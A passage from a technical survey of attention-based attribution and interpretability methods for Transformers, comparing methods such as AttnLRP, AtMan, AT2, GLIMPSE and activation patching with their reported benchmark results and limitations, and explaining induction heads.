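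An ordinary Transformer applies softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the principle behind AttnLRP than to its results on standard models. Treating all three factors as one operation would also remove the ambiguity, since AttnLRP's general rule for N factors gives each factor 1/N of the relevance, which is 8 here. You et al. suggest something similar for attention, with rules for larger blocks instead of single multiplications, but leave it for future work.

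Their second experiment is more relevant to practice. They fine-tuned BERT on two sets of film reviews, compared both methods with leave-one-out scores, and ran masking tests.

| Data and ranking | Correlation with leave-one-out | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Difference (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
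| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out scores much better than AttnLRP on SST, and about equally well on IMDB. In the masking tests reported by You et al., AttnLRP does better only on SST, and only when the most relevant tokens are masked first. CP-LRP is ahead on every measure on IMDB, although the paper describes AttnLRP as the better method in these tests.

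The SST result is surprising because attention readjusts when a token is left out, an effect that AttnLRP tries to capture and CP-LRP ignores. You et al. attribute the result to the linear approximation of softmax, which describes small changes in the attention scores, whereas removing a token is a large change. They then switched off softmax propagation in one layer at a time, and agreement with the leave-one-out scores improved most for the middle and later layers.

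Leave-one-out scores are not a perfect standard, however. On IMDB, they separated relevant from irrelevant tokens only half as well as either version of LRP. Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so removing one word changes the model's output little even if the model relies on every repetition. The experiment also covers only one architecture, and AttnLRP's clearest gains were on much larger language models.

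### Relevance for positions

The relevance that reaches a token's first vector belongs partly to the word or patch and partly to its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods lose the second part. If a model adds a position vector P_i to the embedding E_i, the basic rule for sums gives the position its share:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(P_i + E_i)$$

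Many language models, including LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, use rotary encoding instead, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the token's position. For these models, the method assigns half of the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. This requires relevance to reach the queries and keys, so it works with AttnLRP but not with CP-LRP. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its position in all layers. The final scores no longer sum to the output because the method drops negative values.

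On LLaMA 2 7B, fine-tuned on IMDB, adding positional relevance raised the area under the curve for restoring the most relevant tokens first from 0.779 to 0.796. With LLaMA 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, the area rose from 0.365 to 0.377. Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and sometimes better, so the omitted relevance is substantial.

Some of the improvement may come from how the method adds up layers. Without the step that collects positive relevance from each layer separately, the IMDB score fell to 0.759, below that of plain AttnLRP.

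On DeiT, a family of Vision Transformers, including positions made the heatmaps cover more of the object, and overlap with the true outline rose by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points depending on model size. Results also improved at every size in the test where the least relevant patches were removed first. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the smallest model did worse with positions included (3.58 against 2.80, where lower is better). Including positions seems to help more in finding the whole object than in finding the few patches that matter most.

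### Rules for operations instead of layers

All these methods need code written for each architecture. The library *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers (LXT)*, which implements AttnLRP, works from a modified copy of each supported model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) proposes DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. PyTorch already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same graph backward.

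The main obstacle is that the graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so PyTorch doesn't keep a and b, but LRP needs them to split the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the split and leaves a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. It continues along the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the postponed steps. For additions, it splits relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values, so 1,000 and −999 receive almost equal positive shares, as in Chefer and colleagues' rescaling.

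DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. These included language, image and audio models, as well as Mamba, which isn't a Transformer. Coverage only means that a rule exists for an operation, and the faithfulness tests included only four of the models.

On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP in a masking test (1.46 for both). It processed more images per second (9.7 against 6.0) but used more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). To get this result, Lee and Millan Arias used the γ-rule with hand-picked values and skipped softmax, as CP-LRP does. DynamicLRP therefore saves the work of rewriting the model, but the user still has to choose the rules and state them when reporting the heatmap.

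## Attributing generated text and image-text answers to their inputs

The methods so far explain one number, such as a classifier's score for "zebra". A language model computes new scores for each token it writes, so a 200-token reply has 200 numbers to explain. Models that also read images have a second kind of input, which some process in a separate stack of layers.

### What changes when the model writes text

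Each generated token has its own attribution, and each becomes part of the input for all later tokens. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a small language model answers a question about a football report. The model writes that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards, then lists all three distances as 27, 21 and 25. It could have copied the second "21" from its own first sentence. A method that scores only the report may therefore find little support for the second "21", although the number originally came from the report.

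If the report comes before the question, the causal mask prevents the question from changing the vectors at the report's positions. The question can affect only what later positions take from the report.

Exact removal tests are slow on long prompts, since an 8,000-token document requires 8,001 runs of the model. The faster estimate by Liaw and colleagues avoids this, but its guarantee depends on how tokens are removed. They gradually mask attention to the token, and note that researchers haven't agreed on a standard way to remove one. Methods that use second derivatives are also slow. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the inputs into overlapping windows cut the time to 690 seconds but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

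### Choosing the target

Before computing an attribution for generated text, one has to decide exactly what to explain:

1. Choose the words, either a single token such as "21" or a whole statement.
2. Keep the reply fixed. Give the model the prompt and the reply as written, and don't let it write a new reply after removing part of the prompt.
3. For a single token, take its logit (its score before softmax) or its log-probability at the position just before it. For a statement Y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, add up the log-probabilities:

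$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid X, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

4. Choose the sources to score, such as tokens, sentences or passages, and decide whether earlier parts of the reply count as sources.

One forward pass gives every term in the sum, so a long statement takes about as much computation as a single token. But the sum combines effects on different parts of the statement. Removing the sentence that introduces Rackers may lower the probability of the name, while removing the distances lowers the probability of "21". This makes "21" the better target for checking the number.

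As with class scores before softmax, explaining the logit of "21" can highlight text that supports "25" just as much. To find out why the model wrote "21" rather than "25", one can explain the difference between the two logits.

### Suppressing attention to one token

To avoid the unnatural prompts that deletion can create, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, leave the text unchanged and weaken the model's attention to a token. For token i, AtMan multiplies column i of the attention scores by 1 − f, before softmax and in every layer and head. The default f is 0.9. The token's importance is the resulting increase in the loss L, the negative log-probability of the target:

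$$E_i = L(\text{target} \mid \text{attention to } i \text{ suppressed}) - L(\text{target})$$

The loss for "fries" after "Ben likes to eat burgers and" was 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect, with a score of 14.2.

But multiplying the scores doesn't always suppress a token. In the three-token head from the first section, multiplying Token 1's score by 0.1 lowers it from 2 to 0.2 and reduces its weight from 0.665 to 0.247. Token 3's score is 0, so multiplying it has no effect. A token with a score of −2 would go up to −0.2 and receive more attention than before.

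Suppressing one image patch often has little effect because neighbouring patches show the same object. AtMan therefore also suppresses every patch whose initial embedding has a cosine similarity s of at least 0.7 with the chosen patch's, multiplying its scores by 1 − 0.9s. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried adding a negative number to the scores, which always lowers the weight. Addition worked slightly better for single patches but slightly worse with the similarity rule, so they kept multiplication.

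The AtMan paper tested its method on GPT-J, a text model, and MAGMA, which reads images and text. Both have about 6 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of each heatmap's total score that fell inside the annotated answer or object. I calculated the first row from the average size of the annotations.

| Method | Answers in text passages (SQuAD) | Objects in photographs (OpenImages) |
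|---|---|---|
| Same score everywhere | about 2 | about 56 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 55.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| Gradient × input | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Relevance combined with attention gradients | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |

The text results are strong, although AtMan is only one point ahead of Chefer and colleagues' relevance method. The image results are weaker than they look because the objects cover 56% of the average photograph. A uniform heatmap would score about as well as Grad-CAM, and AtMan scores less than ten points higher. Both columns measure the plausibility of the explanations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

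Rollout did worse than a uniform map on images. To adapt it to a text generator, Deiseroth and colleagues appended the target to the prompt and traced attention back from it. Much of the total attribution fell on the last two image patches. They suspect the causal mask is the cause, but the mask alone biases rollout toward the first token, so it may not fully explain this result.

AtMan needs about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass, while the relevance method needs more than twice as much. But AtMan is slower because it runs the model once per token. It took one to three seconds to explain an image of 144 tokens, roughly ten times as long as the relevance method, though the runs can be done in parallel. For long documents, suppressing whole sentences or paragraphs instead of single tokens reduces the number of runs.

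### Learning which heads to trust

AtMan has to repeat its experiments for every new prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues run removal experiments once, in advance, and use them to learn which heads' attention predicts the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives each head h in layer l one coefficient θ. The score of a source s is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

where a_lh(s) is the total attention weight that the head puts on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the statement. With equal coefficients, this is ordinary averaging over heads. Learned coefficients can ignore heads that mostly attend to attention sinks.

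To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 prompts with replies and made 32 altered versions of each. In each version, they removed every context token with 50% probability by blocking attention to it in all layers and heads. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the model's original statement.

Removing half the text at random works better than leave-one-out when a document repeats information. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of zero because the other is still present. With random removal, the other sentence is missing half the time, so removing either one lowers the probability by 0.4 on average.

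Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They measured how much a statement's log-probability dropped after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 did better than gradients and plain averaging on both measures, and averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 roughly matched a linear model fitted separately to each reply, which needs at least 32 extra runs each time. The comparison with gradients somewhat favours AT2, because both measures involve removing sources and AT2 was trained to predict the effects of removal.

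Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for sentences. But the coefficients are specific to each model. Phi-3.5-mini's largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while Llama's were spread across the network.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as fitting a separate model to each of 2,000 replies using 32 passes per reply. After that, scoring a reply takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when AT2 has to recompute attention weights that FlashAttention didn't store, so it is fast enough to use while answering questions. On HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant, answers improved when the model answered again using only the passages AT2 ranked highest.

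AT2 can also attribute a final answer to the reasoning that some models write before it. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, it treated sentences or tokens of this reasoning as sources. The scores show which sources affect the probability of the answer, which helps check whether the model relied on a particular step.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum of attention can't capture interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. An attention head also attends to whatever helps predict the whole distribution over next tokens. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely, the head may attend to evidence for "dog" even though the model writes "cat".

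*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests four methods that use removal or similar changes to the context, and finds that a supporting passage can score low if the model learned the same fact in training. After fine-tuning LLaMA 3 8B on part of the material, the rankings of passages agreed with the earlier ones by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls such scores unfaithful. I think that goes too far, because the fine-tuned model does need the passage less. But a low score doesn't show that a passage fails to support the answer. AT2 probably has the same limitation, because it learns from removals.

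### Following an answer through a conversation

When an AI agent answers after many turns, its reply often draws on its own earlier summaries. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. A single scoring of the whole conversation gave the most weight to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The promise was based on the agent's own earlier assessment, which combined the customer's health reason with an insurance record.

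Tokengeist applies an existing scorer repeatedly. It finds the earlier turns that matter most for a statement, up to three, then explains each the same way, to a depth of eight. It stops at messages from the user or the system. When it reaches the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, it moves to the turn in which the agent called the tool and continues from there.

Tang and colleagues compared this with a single pass on 3,099 statements from customer-service conversations. "Links" is the F1 score for the connections between turns, and "sources" is the percentage of original sources found.

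| Scorer and model | Links, single pass | Links, repeated | Sources, single pass | Sources, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention, Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 89.1 |
| AT2, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 40.3 | 21.0 | 88.0 |
| Average attention, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 55.0 | 16.0 | 88.5 |
| AT2, Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 62.8 | 23.3 | 89.3 |
| Text similarity, no attention | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |

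Repeating the attribution helps far more than choosing between AT2 and average attention, and AT2's learned coefficients give no consistent advantage here. Even text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, finds most of the sources when applied repeatedly. Finding the right sources is therefore weak evidence that a scorer reflects the model's computation.

GPT-4.1 generated these conversations, but the scores came from Llama and Qwen, so the results concern where information came from rather than how GPT-4.1 used it. Language models also produced the correct answers, and people checked a sample. But repeated attribution also did better when Llama and Qwen explained their own replies.

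### Images and text in one stack or two

The way to explain an image-text model depends on where the model combines the two kinds of input. Some models, including VisualBERT, an early model for answering questions about pictures, and many newer models that generate text, place image and text tokens in one sequence and process them with ordinary self-attention. The gradient-weighted rule for self-attention applies to these models without changes. The row for [CLS], or for the position that predicts the next word, contains scores for both image patches and words.

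Other models keep separate sequences and connect them through cross-attention, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other. With 20 words and 36 image regions, a map of words attending to regions has 20 rows and 36 columns. Maps of different shapes can't simply be multiplied across layers as in rollout. LXMERT uses cross-attention in both directions, known as co-attention.

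In their second 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues handle this by keeping four tables. R^tt and R^ii record how text tokens depend on text and image tokens on image, and both start as identity matrices. R^ti records how text depends on the image and R^it the reverse, and both start at zero. Let Ā again be a layer's gradient-weighted attention map. When text attends to text, R^tt follows the rule for ordinary self-attention, and R^ti changes in the same way:

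$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + \bar A R^{ti}$$

This second update is necessary because text tokens may already contain information from the image, which they pass on to each other. When text attends to the image, the update is

$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar R^{tt})^\top \bar A\, \bar R^{ii}, \qquad R^{tt} \leftarrow R^{tt} + \bar A R^{it}$$

A bar on R means that the part added to the identity matrix has been rescaled so that each of its rows sums to 1. Without this rescaling, the small gradients would make earlier mixing almost disappear next to the identity matrix. The last term accounts for text information that had already entered the image tokens and now returns to the text tokens. The rules for image tokens are the same with t and i exchanged.

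A case with two image patches and one word shows why the earlier mixing matters. Suppose the word's gradient-weighted attention to the patches is 0.4 and 0.1, and the patches have already exchanged information:

$$\bar R^{ii} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (0.4,\ 0.1)\,\bar R^{ii} = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The cross-attention map alone makes the first patch look four times as important. But the first position already contained a lot from the second patch, so both patches get the same score. (The factor for the text side would scale both equally.)

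An encoder-decoder model needs fewer tables because information flows only from the encoder to the decoder. The object detector DETR encodes the image once and then uses a set of decoder tokens, each of which can detect one object. A decoder token's row in the decoder-to-encoder table is the heatmap for its object.

Chefer and colleagues removed image tokens from LXMERT's input on 10,000 questions and measured the area under the accuracy curve. For DETR, they turned heatmaps into object masks for 5,000 photographs and measured the masks' average precision.

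| Method | LXMERT, most relevant removed first (lower is better) | LXMERT, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | DETR masks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 0.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 59.21 | 60.08 | 2.3 |
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 5.6 |
| LRP stopped at the last layer | 52.82 | 60.90 | 4.7 |
| Relevance combined with attention gradients | 52.75 | 61.46 | 7.2 |
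| Cross-attention rules | 51.10 | 63.24 | 13.1 |

The differences on LXMERT are small partly because the model can answer many questions without the picture. The gain on DETR is larger, but the test was lenient, counting a mask as correct at an overlap of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.5 and leaving out small objects. On VisualBERT, which has no cross-attention, the new rules and the older relevance method performed almost equally in the test that removed image tokens. This suggests that the additional rules matter mainly in models with separate sequences.

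### One heatmap for a whole answer

Newer models that generate text from images often put everything in one sequence, but they have many more layers and write whole sentences. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, adapts gradient-weighted attention to them in three ways. GLIMPSE gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive. It gives more weight to layers with large gradients and to later layers. It then combines the heatmaps of all generated tokens into one, with weights

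$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

where p_t is the probability the model gave token t and a_t is the token's average relevance to the prompt. In an answer that wrongly mentions noodles in a dish, "noodles" had a low probability, so its heatmap counts for little in the total. That makes the combined map cleaner, but someone investigating the error should look at the heatmap for "noodles" alone.

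Shen tested the method on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and compared the resulting heatmaps with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. In the other two tests, Shen removed the top 15% of patches from the image or added them to a blurred copy.

| Method | Correlation with human attention | Removal (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.010 | 0.945 | 0.032 |
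| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.813 | 0.115 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.872 | 0.124 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | −0.153 | 0.943 | 0.120 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.802 | 0.170 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.718 | 0.276 |
| Human attention | – | 0.707 | 0.344 |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary rule comes from favouring later layers. Without that preference, GLIMPSE's correlation with human attention fell from 0.250 to −0.167, while averaging the heads equally lowered it only to 0.234. The preference is a fixed setting, and Shen reports the settings that scored best, so a different model may need different settings.

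The human maps did better than GLIMPSE in both masking tests, but GLIMPSE isn't always wrong when it differs from them. When asked what kind of tennis court a picture showed, people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines for the model's correct answer, "clay". GLIMPSE needs one backward pass per generated token, so long answers take a lot of computation to explain.

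### Robot actions

*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) extends GLIMPSE to models that control robots. The test model, Evo-1, processes camera images and an instruction in a self-attention stack. A separate decoder starts with random noise and refines it into 50 future actions over 32 steps. At every step, the action tokens use cross-attention to draw on the images, the instruction and the robot's current state.

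Actions are lists of numbers, so there is no word or class to use as the target. GRAF-VLA instead uses the sum of the squared decoder outputs over all steps, which requires only one backward pass. This target favours large outputs because the gradient of a squared output is close to zero when the output is close to zero. The heatmap can therefore miss the reason for a small movement.

GRAF-VLA computes one map from the self-attention stack and another from the decoder's cross-attention, then adds them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Chefer and colleagues' rules would instead multiply the two kinds of map, tracing the decoder's cross-attention back to the original patches.

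Agrawal and colleagues removed or kept image patches while a simulated robot carried out its task. Their baseline, AGVP, averages raw attention over early layers. The table gives the percentage of tasks the robot completed.

| Test | Random patches | AGVP | GRAF-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 65.8 | 35.4 | 18.8 |
| Meta-World, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 12.6 | 22.8 | 47.8 |
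| LIBERO, top 10% removed (lower is better) | 84.5 | 41.5 | 59.5 |
| LIBERO, only top 30% kept (higher is better) | 4.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| LIBERO, only top 70% kept (higher is better) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 86.0 |

GRAF-VLA is clearly better on Meta-World, but AGVP is better on LIBERO when few patches are removed or kept. Agrawal and colleagues also tuned GRAF-VLA's settings with this kind of test but left AGVP's unchanged. On Meta-World, they also measured how far removing patches shifted a single prediction, without letting the robot act on it. AGVP did slightly better on this measure, with a shift of 15.12 against 14.75 when the top 20% of patches were removed. A small change in one prediction can evidently lead to a failed task when the robot keeps acting on altered images.

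Some heatmaps also highlight corners of the image that have nothing to do with the task. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this to Vision Transformers storing information about the whole image in background patches. An operator could wrongly conclude that the robot was reacting to something in the corner.

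## Finding out why a head attends where it does

A heatmap that highlights "key" as the source of a singular verb doesn't show why the head attended to that word or what it copied from it. Separate parts of the head's weights determine where it attends and what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how to study each part on its own in Transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers.

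### Where a head looks and what it writes

Let x_i be the vector of token i as it enters the head. The attention score of token i for token j, and what the head then adds to token i, are

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt d}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,x_j W_{VO}$$

$$W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top, \qquad W_{VO} = W_V W_O$$

The query-key circuit, W_QK, determines where the head attends. The value-output circuit, W_VO, determines what a token contributes once the head attends to it. Elhage and colleagues write token vectors as columns, so their products appear in the reverse order. In BERT-base, both matrices have 768 × 768 entries but a rank of at most 64.

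Queries and keys have no fixed meaning separately, because the attention scores depend only on the product W_QK. For example, doubling every query and halving every key would leave all scores unchanged.

One can study the value-output part alone by running the model, saving its attention maps, and running it again with those maps fixed. If the model has no feed-forward layers and we ignore normalization, the next-word scores are then a linear function of the input tokens. CP-LRP makes the same simplification by treating attention weights as constants.

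In a one-layer model, both circuits can be written as tables with one row and one column per token in the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, but the largest ones can explain odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must then also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the query-key circuit depends only on "keep" and the current token, and the value-output circuit only on "keep" and the next token, so the head can't link "in" to "mind".

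### An induction head, step by step

With two layers, one head can change what another head looks for. The best-known example is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", it predicts B. Take the sequence A B C A, with one head per layer:

1. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The vector at B now also contains "preceded by A".
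2. In layer 2, the last A produces a query that matches keys containing "preceded by A".
3. Only B has such a key, so the induction head attends to B.
4. The value-output circuit copies B's identity to the last position and raises the score of B as the next word.

If a match scores 4 and everything else scores 0, the last A has these attention weights in layer 2:

| Position | Token | Added in layer 1 | Score | Attention weight |
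|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 4 | 0.948 |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | 0.017 |

The map correctly shows that the prediction came from B, but the head attended to B because of the A before it, which the layer 2 map gives almost no weight. If D stood in B's place, the head would attend to D just as strongly and predict D.

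Layer 1 adds x_{j−1} W_VO^(1) to the vector of token j, so the layer 2 score contains the term

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\;x_i\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(x_{j-1}W_{VO}^{(1)}\big)^\top$$

This compares the current token with the token before j. Elhage and colleagues call it K-composition, because an earlier head has changed the keys.

Attention rollout misses this mechanism. It multiplies attention maps to track how content moves through one head and then another, but this doesn't show how one head affects where another attends. For the last A in the example, rollout gives the four tokens scores of 0.246, 0.241, 0.259 and 0.254. The highest score goes to C, which isn't used to predict B.

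Gradients can also miss the first A. Elhage and colleagues point out that when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the softmax is saturated, so small changes to the key hardly affect the attention. At a weight of 0.948, the derivative of the weight with respect to its own score is 0.049. If the match scored 10 instead of 4, the derivative would be about 0.0001.

To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave the model random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics couldn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token. The weights also fitted the account. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying, which indicate that the matrices on average map tokens to themselves. A later correction to one diagram showed that two of these heads also draw on a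 head that attends to the last several tokens.

Other models can produce the same attention map as the layer 2 head through a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that in GPT-2 an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, which the induction head then shifts forward by one.

### Evidence that these heads support copying

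Olsson and colleagues studied 34 language models to find out how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they define as predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attended to the token that should come next and raised that token's score.

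In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the loss difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, which means that the model gave the correct 500th token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th token. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that these heads form later when contexts are longer.

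The change also caused new errors. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". After the change, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" there, as one would expect from a head that repeats what came before.

Two things that form at the same time may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction easier. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

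$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here α is a learned number for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The mixing does the job of the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. With the mixing, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without it.

Removing heads from trained models gave the most direct evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared with the induction heads. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this test on their largest models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

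| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The case for "most" is weaker for large models than it may appear from the table, because other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could form at the same time, and a larger model has more heads available for them.

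Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding next word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category when the text contained lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue pear: 3". Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, so a head's behaviour on one kind of text doesn't fully describe what it does.

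### Switching off a head or swapping its output

An interpretation of an attention map can be tested if it predicts what changing the head will do. The simplest change is to switch the head off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is often better, because later layers may depend on a part of the output that is the same for every text.

Swapping activations is more specific. Suppose a head attends from the verb position to "key" in "The key to the cabinets", and the proposed interpretation is that it passes on the subject's number. The test needs a second sentence that differs only in that respect:

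1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", and save the head's output for the first sentence.
2. Measure the score of "is" minus the score of "are" for both. Call the results m₁ and m₂.
3. Run the second sentence again with the head's saved output from the first, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Measure the new difference, m_swap, and calculate how much of the gap the swap closed:

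$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_2}{m_1 - m_2}$$

If m₁ is 3, m₂ is −2 and m_swap is 1, the effect is 0.6. This means the head's output can shift the prediction 60% of the way from plural to singular, which supports the interpretation. An effect near zero would be evidence against it, even if the attention map sharply highlights "key".

One can also swap the attention weights and the value vectors separately. A head that attends to the subject should attend to the same position in both sentences, so swapping only its weights should change little, and swapping only its value vectors should transfer the subject's number. If the opposite happened, the head's effect would depend on where it attends rather than on what it copies from the subject.

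If switching off a head has no effect, the head may still matter, because another head may do the same job or take it over. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing a model's ability to repeat a name required changing 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers kept the attention of the other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to the name to compensate. Switching off heads in groups, with the rest held fixed, can reveal such backups.

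A positive result can mislead as well. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Searching for important heads carries the same risk. If none of a model's 1,024 heads mattered, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag about 51. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the heads on one set of sentences, testing them on another, and repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

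### Breaking an attention score into pairs of features

Swapping can show that a head matters without showing which properties of the two tokens made it attend. To find these properties, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic use sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that approximate each token's vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

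If feature a has direction u_a and strength f_a(i) at token i, the vector is

$$x_i = \sum_a f_a(i)\,u_a + b + e_i$$

where b is a constant and e_i is the error, the part that the features don't explain. Multiplying out the attention score then gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{a,b'} f_a(i)\,f_{b'}(j)\;u_a W_{QK} u_{b'}^\top + \text{terms with } b \text{ or } e$$

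The terms add up exactly to the score, and sorting them by size shows which pairs contributed most. A separate calculation, called head loadings, uses the value-output circuit to find which heads carried a given feature from one token to another.

One prompt given to Claude 3.5 Haiku mentions Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". The table illustrates what Kamath and colleagues found, with invented numbers:

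| Feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature: follows "Mary" | Key feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 1.5 |

An attention map would show only the result of the total score, 3.7. The table separates two reasons for that score. One is the match an induction head makes, and the other is that both tokens belong to the name of a relative.

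A simpler prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with another "Aunt". The heads that copied "Sally" seemed to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the input to the relevant heads' query-key circuits. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The value-output circuits still received the original features, so the change came from where the heads attended.

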